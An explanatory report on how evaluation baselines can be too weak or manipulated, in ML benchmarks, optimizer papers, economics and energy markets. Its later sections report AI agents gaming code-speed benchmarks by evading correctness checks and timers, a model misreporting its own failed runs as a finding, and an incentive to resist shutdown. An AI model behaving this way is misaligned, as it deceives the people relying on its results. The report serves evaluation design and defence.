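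Fresh votes don't help when a developer publicly releases several nearly identical models, since each one is another chance to get lucky. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models when they submit them. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. In the example of the two identical copies, if the developer had ranked the copy with 1052 above the copy with 1069, both would get 1052. With the opposite ranking, the higher-scoring copy would keep its 1069, the same score it would have had without a duplicate.

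A duplicate gives developers almost no advantage as long as they rank their models before seeing the votes. Adding one still slightly changes the pool of opponents, but Hays and colleagues prove that any gain from this shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. In their simulations, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers misranked some of their own models.

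### Which reference to use

The best reference depends on which models the evaluator needs to compare. The table combines the advice of Don-Yehiya and colleagues with the tournament of Xu and colleagues, for a benchmark with N prompts:

| What the evaluator needs | Reference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| To judge one upgrade | The existing version | N |
| To rank three models | Every pair | 3N |
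| To answer a few specific questions | Only the relevant pairs | N per pair |
| To rank M models, with a large budget | Every pair | N × M(M − 1)/2 |
| To rank M models, with a medium budget | Several anchors, or opponents of similar strength | N per model for each anchor or opponent |
| To rank M models, with a small budget | One mid-ranked anchor | About N × M |

For three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside anchor. Evaluators who can use several anchors should choose ones with different strengths, like P and Q in the example. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, adding anchors made the rankings more accurate on average, but choosing a reasonable first anchor instead of the strongest model helped more.

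"Mid-ranked" means mid-ranked among the models being compared, so an evaluator who ranks only leading models needs a strong anchor. Anchors also go out of date as models improve. The current Arena-Hard anchor, o3-mini, was the most informative choice for the 22 models in the study, but it is probably too weak for the best models of late 2026. A pilot with the new models would show whether to replace it. Evaluators should report the informative share with their results so that readers can see when an anchor is becoming less informative.

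Win rates against old and new anchors are not comparable. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, won 70.4% of comparisons on the first AlpacaEval and 5.8% on version 2.0, which changed both the anchor and the judge. An evaluator who replaces an anchor should run some of the models already tested against the new anchor, with the same judge, to show how much of the change in win rate comes from the anchor.

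A developer deciding whether to replace a model with an upgrade doesn't need a third model as an anchor. In a direct comparison, every prompt that doesn't end in a tie helps decide between the two versions, so 617 such prompts are enough to detect a 5-point edge. Detecting the same edge by comparing each version with o3 would take about 1,372 prompts, with two judgments per prompt. The direct result applies only to those two versions, so it doesn't show how the upgrade compares with a competitor's model.

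## Judging a reported gain over a baseline

A pairwise benchmark compares every model with the same anchor, but researchers who publish a new method usually choose their own baseline and run it themselves. They know their method well and want it to succeed, and they may have little experience with the baseline. A paper can therefore include a weak baseline without anyone intending to mislead.

For speedups, the effect is a simple multiplication:

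reported speedup = speedup over the best competitor × (baseline's time ÷ best competitor's time).

A method half as fast as the best competitor looks 50 times faster than a baseline that is 100 times too slow.

### Learned solvers for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use machine learning to speed up solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity and pressure change over space and time. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared a learned solver for fluid-related equations with a standard numerical method on speed. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the learned solver was faster. The baseline was weak in 60 of those 76 (79%). They considered 14 of the remaining comparisons fair and two doubtful.

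A fair comparison had to follow two rules:

1. **Compare at equal accuracy or equal runtime.** Standard solvers usually divide space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. In two dimensions, a grid ten times coarser in each direction has 100 times fewer cells, and the solver can often take longer time steps as well. Someone who ignores accuracy could therefore "show" that a solver is hundreds of times faster than itself.
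2. **Compare with an efficient method.** Some numerical methods are orders of magnitude faster than others on the same equation, and even specialists find it hard to predict which will be fastest.

One of the most cited articles broke the first rule. Its learned solver took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a standard solver on a 256 × 256 grid, but the standard solver's answer was much more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim matched the learned solver's accuracy using a different standard method on a 7 × 7 grid. The learned solver's speed advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times, and even then it ran on a graphics processor while the standard solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

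They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. These are six of the ten:

| Equation | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (the example above) | 1,000× faster | 7× faster | Equal accuracy |
| Advection (transport by a current) | 24× faster | 10× slower | Equal accuracy |
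| Burgers' (a simple model of shock waves) | 22–75× faster | 4–10× slower | Equal accuracy |
| Fluid flow (another article) | 80× faster | Slightly slower | Efficient method |
| Burgers' (another article) | 4–8× fewer unknowns | 2–4× fewer unknowns | Efficient method |
| Poisson (used to find pressure) | 12× faster | 35–500× slower | Efficient method |

The team behind the 80-fold claim later tested a stronger baseline itself, and found that it beat a similar learned solver.

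The 79% depends on expert judgment, but McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven agreed, six disagreed and two added information. As a result, McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in their list of 76 and one of their ten reproductions. They chose mainly highly cited articles on simple problems to reproduce, so the ten are not a random sample.

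### Why the largest claims had the weakest baselines

None of the 14 fair comparisons had a headline speedup of more than 5 times. Every headline claim of a speedup of 100 times or more, including one of a million times, came from a comparison with a weak baseline.

Suppose a new method is equally likely to be ten times slower than the best competitor, just as fast, or ten times faster. Half of researchers compare their method with the best competitor, and the other half use a baseline 100 times slower than that competitor. They publish only if their method looks faster.

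| True speed against the best competitor | Result with the strong baseline | Result with the weak baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10× slower | Unpublished | "10× faster" |
| Equal | Unpublished | "100× faster" |
| 10× faster | "10× faster" | "1,000× faster" |

Only half of the researchers used a weak baseline, but they produced three quarters of the published claims and every claim of a speedup of 100 times or more. A method with a claimed speedup of 10 times is as likely to be ten times slower than the best competitor as ten times faster.

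McGreivy and Hakim found evidence that researchers leave out unfavorable comparisons. They examined 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a type of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only five reported in the abstract how much time or computation the network took relative to a standard method, and only seven reported it anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

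### Optimizers and under-tuned competitors

In language-model research, a weak baseline is often a good method with bad settings. Most developers use AdamW as their optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in a model's parameters. Many papers have claimed that a newer optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those developers had claimed for the newer optimizers.

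The team tuned every optimizer separately, including AdamW. On models of up to about 500 million parameters, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text). They repeated this until no change helped. They calculated how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each competitor. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match what another optimizer achieves with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

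Measured by data used rather than time, no optimizer achieved more than about a 1.4-fold speedup, and the best ones fell to about 1.1-fold on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest optimizers also do more calculation per step, adding as much as 10% even when well implemented, which could cancel a 1.1-fold gain. On ten standard benchmarks, the 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.0% with Muon, one of the leading new optimizers, and 67.2% with AdamW.

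A comparison between two optimizers can be unfair even when both use the same settings. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. A lead halfway through a training run also may not last, because people usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the ranking can reverse as they do.

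Tuning the baseline carefully helps. The developers of the optimizer Soap tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But careful tuning can miss a problem elsewhere in the setup. Sophia's developers also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

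Similar problems have appeared in other fields. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues retested methods for metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. They compared the methods under equal conditions and found that most of the progress reported over the years disappeared.

### Measuring the starting model properly

When researchers train an existing model further, the baseline is the same model before the extra training. They can mismeasure the baseline's score by testing the model only once or with settings that don't suit it.

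*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examines models trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems. A popular test, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points when the researchers changed only the random seed, which determines the answers a model samples. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

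The researchers then retested several published models under standard conditions. Reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant improvement to small models that started from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It helped models that started from Qwen2.5-Math more, but they often still did worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Training on worked examples gave more consistent gains. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests and using the best sampling settings for each model.

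Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for starting scores that were too low. One of them, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a set of 500 math problems after training with random rewards, and 28.8 points with correct ones. *Spurious Rewards* gave the model's starting score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert's team had measured about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gains shrink to about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct ones.

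A model's starting score can be low because the prompt is unsuitable, the answer length is limited, or the grading software fails to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected format. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to work around these problems, which raises its score without making it better at math.

However, Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and didn't rerun the models. For random rewards, that leaves one result missing:

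| | Original test settings | Better test settings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 64% |
| After training | 70% | Unknown |

The gain is still 21 points if better settings would also raise the trained model by 15 points, to 85%, but it is 6 points if they wouldn't help that model at all. A reader raised this objection, and the three replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models hadn't been released. They argued that if better test settings alone can produce much of the gain, the papers haven't shown that training improved the model's reasoning. They asked researchers to publish trained models and individual answers along with their scores.

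The reported gains from random rewards also often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3. *Mirage or Method?* attributes such conflicting results to how well the starting model already suits the task. A gain measured on only one starting model may therefore provide little evidence about the training method.

### People as the baseline

The significance of a claim that AI matches people depends on who the people were, and on their time, tools and pay. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. That would be a much greater achievement if the baseline came from the best of many players rather than an average player.

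The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelancers as its baseline. For each real project, such as a product design or an animation, evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a freelancer delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%.

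The Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reports that the projects represented over 6,000 hours of human work worth more than $140,000. That is roughly $23 an hour, so the index may not show how AI compares with more expensive specialists. A sensible target for parity with the freelancers is 50% rather than 100%, because a second, equally skilled freelancer who did every project would win only about half the time if the evaluators never declared a tie. The target should be somewhat higher if ties are common.

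An employer may care less about whether a model beats a particular person than about whether its work is good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models against the standards it applies to its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. It took place in October 2026 and had 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Employees can ask questions and revise their drafts, so in this respect the test was harder for the models.

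In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing solved tasks keeps a test challenging, but it lowers the average and can hide progress.

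*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, in November. The two models nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but measured against the employee standard, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the full standard. An employer who relied only on the index would have missed a difference that mattered for this kind of work.

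The 17-point gap is less certain evidence about other workplaces. On a test of 11 equally weighted tasks, 17 points is slightly less than two tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the gap considerably.

### When the baseline hides a real advance

A comparison can also be unfair to the new method. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) challenges the finding that the newer optimizers lose most of their advantage on larger models. With the learning rate and weight decay adjusted for model size, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

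Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter runs, and checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search. If the predictions were less accurate for the newer optimizers, they would appear to get worse with size even if they didn't. The two studies also used different training data, so the question remains open, and the answer matters for large budgets. If these speedups carried over to a training run that costs $10 million with AdamW, the same result would cost about $9.1 million with a 1.1 times speedup and $7.1 million with a 1.4 times speedup.

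Extra tuning can favor a method just by giving it more chances at a lucky score. Suppose the settings make no difference, but scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above average, and the best of four about 1 point above. If researchers try 100 settings for the baseline and four for a new method that is really 1 point better, the new method will appear about half a point worse. Rerunning each method's chosen settings with new random seeds removes this bias, just as collecting fresh votes does for a model chosen from many versions.

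A noisy baseline can also lead readers to dismiss a real gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements from several training methods fall within the range of the starting model's scores across seeds. That is a good reason to distrust a single run, but requiring a gain between averages to exceed that range is too strict. If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 64 runs has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A 5-point gain would then be too large to attribute to the choice of seed, despite being smaller than the standard deviation of single runs. It could still be specific to those 30 questions.

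A method doesn't have to beat the best competitor to be worth publishing. Learned solvers, for example, are new, while numerical analysts have improved standard solvers for decades. McGreivy and Hakim argue that journals shouldn't reject an article because its method lost to a strong baseline, though they should reject one that makes an unfair comparison. If losing meant rejection, researchers would have even more reason to choose weak baselines.

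### Checks a reader can run

The quickest way to check a reported gain is to look up the baseline's score in other papers or in its developer's own report. If a paper reports 49% for a model that scores 64% elsewhere, the gain may be up to 15 points too high. Readers can't check this when a paper gives only the improvement, which is a good reason to ask for both raw scores.

**Equal tuning effort.** A reader can check how many settings the researchers tried for each method and where the baseline's settings came from. Settings copied from an older paper are a warning sign, especially if the model or data has changed. A best value at the edge of the range tested is also a warning sign. If the highest learning rate tried was the best, a higher one might have been better.

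**Equal compute.** The costs should include everything that a user of the new method would have to pay for. For a learned solver, McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use it before it saves time overall. Rearranging their formula gives

N = (time to generate data + time to train) ÷ [t × (1 − 1/s)],

where t is the standard solver's time per run and s is the learned solver's speedup. Suppose data and training take 100 hours, and the learned solver appears 1,000 times faster than a standard solver that needs 60 seconds. It pays off after about 6,000 runs. If a better standard solver needs only 0.6 seconds for the same accuracy, the learned solver is still 10 times faster, but it now takes about 667,000 runs to pay off.

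If a paper didn't test the strongest known competitor, a reader can sometimes estimate the comparison by dividing the new method's gain over a baseline by the competitor's gain over the same baseline. If both are 80 times faster than the baseline, the new method has no speed advantage. This works only if both figures come from the same task, accuracy and hardware. Sometimes the paper already includes the stronger comparison. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results section or appendix.

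## Protecting a baseline that the scored party can influence

Researchers may use a weak baseline because they don't know of a better one, but an agent that can influence its own baseline has a reason to weaken it. The agent also often understands the task better than the scorer. Forecasters can weaken their baseline with sham accounts and misleading trades. Other agents can do so through their past results, their choice of comparison, the estimate of what would have happened without them, or the measurement itself.

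### Targets based on past results

Organizations often base next year's target on this year's results. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A good result now makes the next target harder to beat, which discourages effort. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a team earns one point for each unit of output above its baseline and loses one for each unit below. It can produce 50 units easily, or 60 with extra work that it considers as bad as losing 4 points. The baseline is 50 in the first period and the team's first-period output in the second.

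| Output in period 1 | Output in period 2 | Net reward with this baseline | Net reward if the baseline stays at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 | 10 + 10 − 8 = **12** |
| 50 | 60 | 0 + 10 − 4 = **6** | 0 + 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 − 10 − 4 = −4 | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best by holding back in the first period. If its outputs are y₁ and y₂, its total bonus is (y₁ − 50) + (y₂ − y₁) = y₂ − 50, so first-period output adds nothing to the total.

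Raising the baseline by only part of the improvement weakens the effect. If the baseline rises by a share λ of the first period's extra output, 10 extra units earn 10 − 10λ over the two periods and cost 4. The extra work is worth doing if λ is below 0.6.

Over many periods, though, even a slow adjustment removes much of the reward. Suppose the baseline moves a share λ of the way toward the latest output each period, and the team discounts future rewards at a rate r per period. One extra unit of output, produced once, is then worth r ÷ (r + λ) points. With a discount rate of 10%, that is 0.17 points if the baseline moves halfway each period and 0.5 points if it moves a tenth of the way.

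*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) also found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labor market competition, but almost none when there was competition. A worker who can go elsewhere doesn't have to accept a harder target. The evidence from real managers is less clear, because *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests used in earlier research could indicate a ratchet effect where none existed.

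The obvious defense is to fix the baseline in advance for several periods, but the agent has to believe that the scorer will stick to it. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that organizations leave some decisions open because contracts are costly to write and it is hard to foresee everything that might happen. Whoever makes those decisions can use what the agent's results have revealed. A fixed baseline also goes out of date and then rewards the agent for progress that everyone has made. Basing the baseline on other agents' results solves both problems, but it gives agents a reason to collude or hold each other back.

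### Rewards for progress that cancel

In reinforcement learning, an agent may reach its goal too rarely to learn from a reward for reaching it alone, so trainers often add rewards for progress. Each compares the agent's new situation with its previous one, which the agent brought about. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

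A loop like this is profitable only if moving away from the goal costs less than moving toward it earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general way to prevent this. The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

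where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state),

because each state in between adds its potential once and subtracts it once. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards may speed up learning, but they don't change which policy is best.

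For example, suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal and doesn't discount future rewards. It earns 1 point for each step closer and loses 1 for each step away, so it has 5 points when it arrives, however many detours it makes. If it lost nothing for stepping away, it would earn an extra point each time it stepped away and back.

Ng and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary. Any other change of this kind, except rescaling the original reward, can alter the best policy in some environments.

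The team's bonuses in the ratchet example canceled in the same way, but that did harm because the bonuses were the team's only reward. Here the agent still receives the full reward for the task. Someone who wants to reward improvement should therefore also reward the level of performance.

The guarantee can fail if a time limit ends the episode in a state whose potential isn't zero, because the agent then gains by ending in a high-potential state. It can also be hard to express useful advice as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler progress rewards without the guarantee. Trainers who use progress rewards should check whether the agent can earn points by going in circles.

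### Baselines that agents choose for themselves

US mutual funds name a benchmark index in their prospectus, and investors compare the fund's returns with it. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named an index that didn't match their holdings. For example, a fund might hold mostly small companies but name an index of large ones.

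Funds that did well against the index they had named still attracted more money afterward, even when Sensoy controlled for performance measures that better fit the fund's style. Sensoy concludes that the evidence is consistent with funds choosing their benchmarks strategically to attract money. *Mutual fund managers*, a study of Norwegian funds, likewise reports "strong circumstantial evidence" of strategic choice. Neither study can rule out that some funds chose badly by accident.

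A poorly matched benchmark can make a fund with no skill look successful. Suppose a fund copies an index of small companies and charges a 1% fee, so it trails that index by 1 point every year. Now suppose the fund names an index of large companies as its benchmark. If the yearly gap between the two indexes' returns is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the fund beats its benchmark in 46% of years.

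Requiring funds to name a benchmark in advance prevents them from waiting to see which index does worst. But they can still name one that fits badly, as some funds in Sensoy's study did. A better defense is for someone else to choose the index based on what the fund holds. That person has to review the choice when the holdings change, and reasonable people may still disagree about which index fits best. An investor can also compare the fund with several plausible indexes and be suspicious if it beats only the one it named.

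### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Some baselines are estimates of what would have happened under different conditions. Electricity grid operators, for example, pay large customers to use less power when demand is high. The payment depends on the operator's estimate of how much the customer would otherwise have used.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, inflated this estimate. The mill used about 95 megawatts of electricity and usually generated almost all of it on site. When the mill joined a program in New England, the program's operator set its baseline as its average daytime use of grid power over five business days in July 2007. On those days, the mill ran its generator at a lower level and bought 30–45 megawatts from the grid instead.

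The mill then went back to its normal consumption and offered almost every business day to reduce it. The operator paid for more than six months, although the mill never cut its consumption in response to the program.

The program updated baselines but left out any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer. Freezing a baseline this way protects honest customers, whose real reductions would otherwise lower it, but it helps only if the baseline was accurate to begin with. The operator accepted nearly all of the Rumford mill's offers, so the mill's inflated baseline stayed in place.

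The mill expected to spend an extra $120,000 on electricity during the five days. The program paid out $3.34 million, of which the mill received $2.84 million. The rest went to the consultant who had proposed the plan and the company that had enrolled the mill. The mill agreed to return its share and pay a $10 million penalty, but because it was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million for both. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that its conduct was fraudulent. FERC also accused a second paper mill, Lincoln, of running its generators less during the same program's baseline period.

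Inflating the baseline was cheap because the baseline period was short. The mill had to buy extra power for 5 days but could collect payments for about 130, so each extra megawatt-hour it bought could earn payment for roughly 26 megawatt-hours. A baseline covering the previous year would have made the scheme far more expensive. Data from before the mill had heard of the program would have been safer still, and would have shown that the mill normally took little power from the grid.

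But older data may not reflect a customer's current needs. A factory that has just closed a production line would have a good reason to join, because the program would pay it for a reduction it had already made.

A random comparison group avoids this problem. Each day, the operator could ask a randomly chosen half of its customers to use less power. The other half's average use would be the baseline. Customers in the comparison group would know that the operator hadn't asked them to cut back, but wasting power would only raise the baseline for others, so customers could gain only by coordinating with each other.

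This method needs many similar customers. If daily use varies between customers with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, comparing two groups of 100 gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which could easily hide a 5% reduction. With 10,000 customers in each group, the standard error is about 0.4 points. A large paper mill may not have one good match. Choosing random days for a single mill wouldn't solve the problem, because the mill could raise its use on days when the operator hadn't asked for a reduction.

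### Penalizing an AI agent's side effects

Designers of AI agents face a similar estimation problem when they want an agent to complete a task without causing unnecessary damage. One approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. The baseline should separate changes the agent caused from those that would have happened anyway.

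*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds. Its main measure of distance, relative reachability, is how much harder it is, on average, to reach each possible state from the current state than from the baseline. Breaking a vase gives a large penalty because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

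The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without the agent. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi toward a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal. If the diner eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state and is penalized, so it takes the sushi off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In another test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain,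 the agent loses 18 points by leaving the vase safe. It does better by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

In two tests by Krakovna and colleagues, a safety penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. They scored behavior from 0 for the undesirable outcome to 1 for the best one. In the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while several versions of the penalty with an inaction baseline scored 0.

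The third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Everything the agent did earlier is part of the baseline, so the agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To account for delayed damage, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. This baseline did well in both the sushi and vase tests.

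A disadvantage of using inaction from the current state as the baseline is that the agent's earlier actions shift it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, a simulation of doing nothing afterward predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized at that point, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it.

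None of the three baselines gives the right incentive in all three examples:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | **Takes it from the diner** | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves it alone | **Puts the vase back** | Closes the door |
| Inaction on the latest step | Leaves it alone | Keeps the vase safe | **Leaves the door open** |

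Krakovna's team favored the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 it recommended measuring inaction from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that neither is enough, because they don't distinguish changes an agent should undo from changes it should keep. The agent should undo changes it made only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the result the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase.

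One proposed solution is to use as the baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the finished task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. The continuing reward might be large enough to outweigh new damage, some tasks have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

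Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent that does nothing while driving a car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that with a crash as the baseline, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A designer could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but would need a different rule for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's related 2021 proposal to compare the agent with one that always hands control to a human. This baseline suits the driving example better, but someone has to estimate how well the human would do.

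When small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the agent does will lead far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting, while a weak one might not prevent real damage.

Researchers haven't settled on a solution. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for much the same reasons as in 2018. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that these penalties work only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because the designer must observe the state of the environment. Nobody can observe that state for an agent working on the open internet.

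### Agents that interfere with the measurement

An agent can raise its score without changing the baseline if it can change how the scorer measures that baseline. This has become a practical problem in tests where AI agents try to make code run faster. The score is usually the speedup over a reference program. The agent's code may run alongside the timer and the reference program, where it could tamper with either of them or with the correctness check.

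In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common machine-learning operations run 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, a standard software library. (CUDA is a system for programming graphics processors.) The newsletter Import AI (2025) soon reported that some of the results were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized and confirmed that the system had sometimes avoided the correctness check.

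Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out that September. It reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for the company's system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a popular benchmark for this kind of code. The average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

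Other evaluators have seen similar behavior. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* repeated a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's o3 model tried to speed up a training script. Another model, acting as judge, flagged all ten runs as cheating. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions to *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

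Speedups can be too high because a program cheats or because the baseline is slower than it should be. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) modified KernelBench by turning on a standard hardware feature that makes the PyTorch baseline faster. It also added hidden tests with different input values to catch programs that worked only on the original ones. One such program, which skipped its calculation entirely, had scored a 374x speedup.

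Together, the changes cut the average speedup of the best model tested, GPT-5.5, from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its programs were on average slower than the baseline. On problems with a single operation, the hidden tests lowered its speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On problems that combined several operations, the faster baseline lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. More of the drop therefore came from an honest but weak baseline than from shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues tested models available in May 2026 and gave them no chance to revise their code, so newer models working as agents may do much better.

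### Keeping the measurement out of reach

The most direct defense is to run the timer and the correctness check where the agent's code can't reach them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs both in separate processes and tests each program as part of a complete AI system. If a program is written to hide work from the timer, that work then either adds to the measured time or leads to wrong answers. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such protections in its specification and rejects any run whose timing is no longer trustworthy.

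These protections can also restrict legitimate programs. Lin and colleagues ban a feature that lets a graphics processor do several things at once, because agents had used it to hide work. They acknowledge that legitimate programs may therefore be unable to match some baseline programs, but expect this to matter little for the most demanding tasks. They also use a language model to inspect every submission, but it may miss new tricks.

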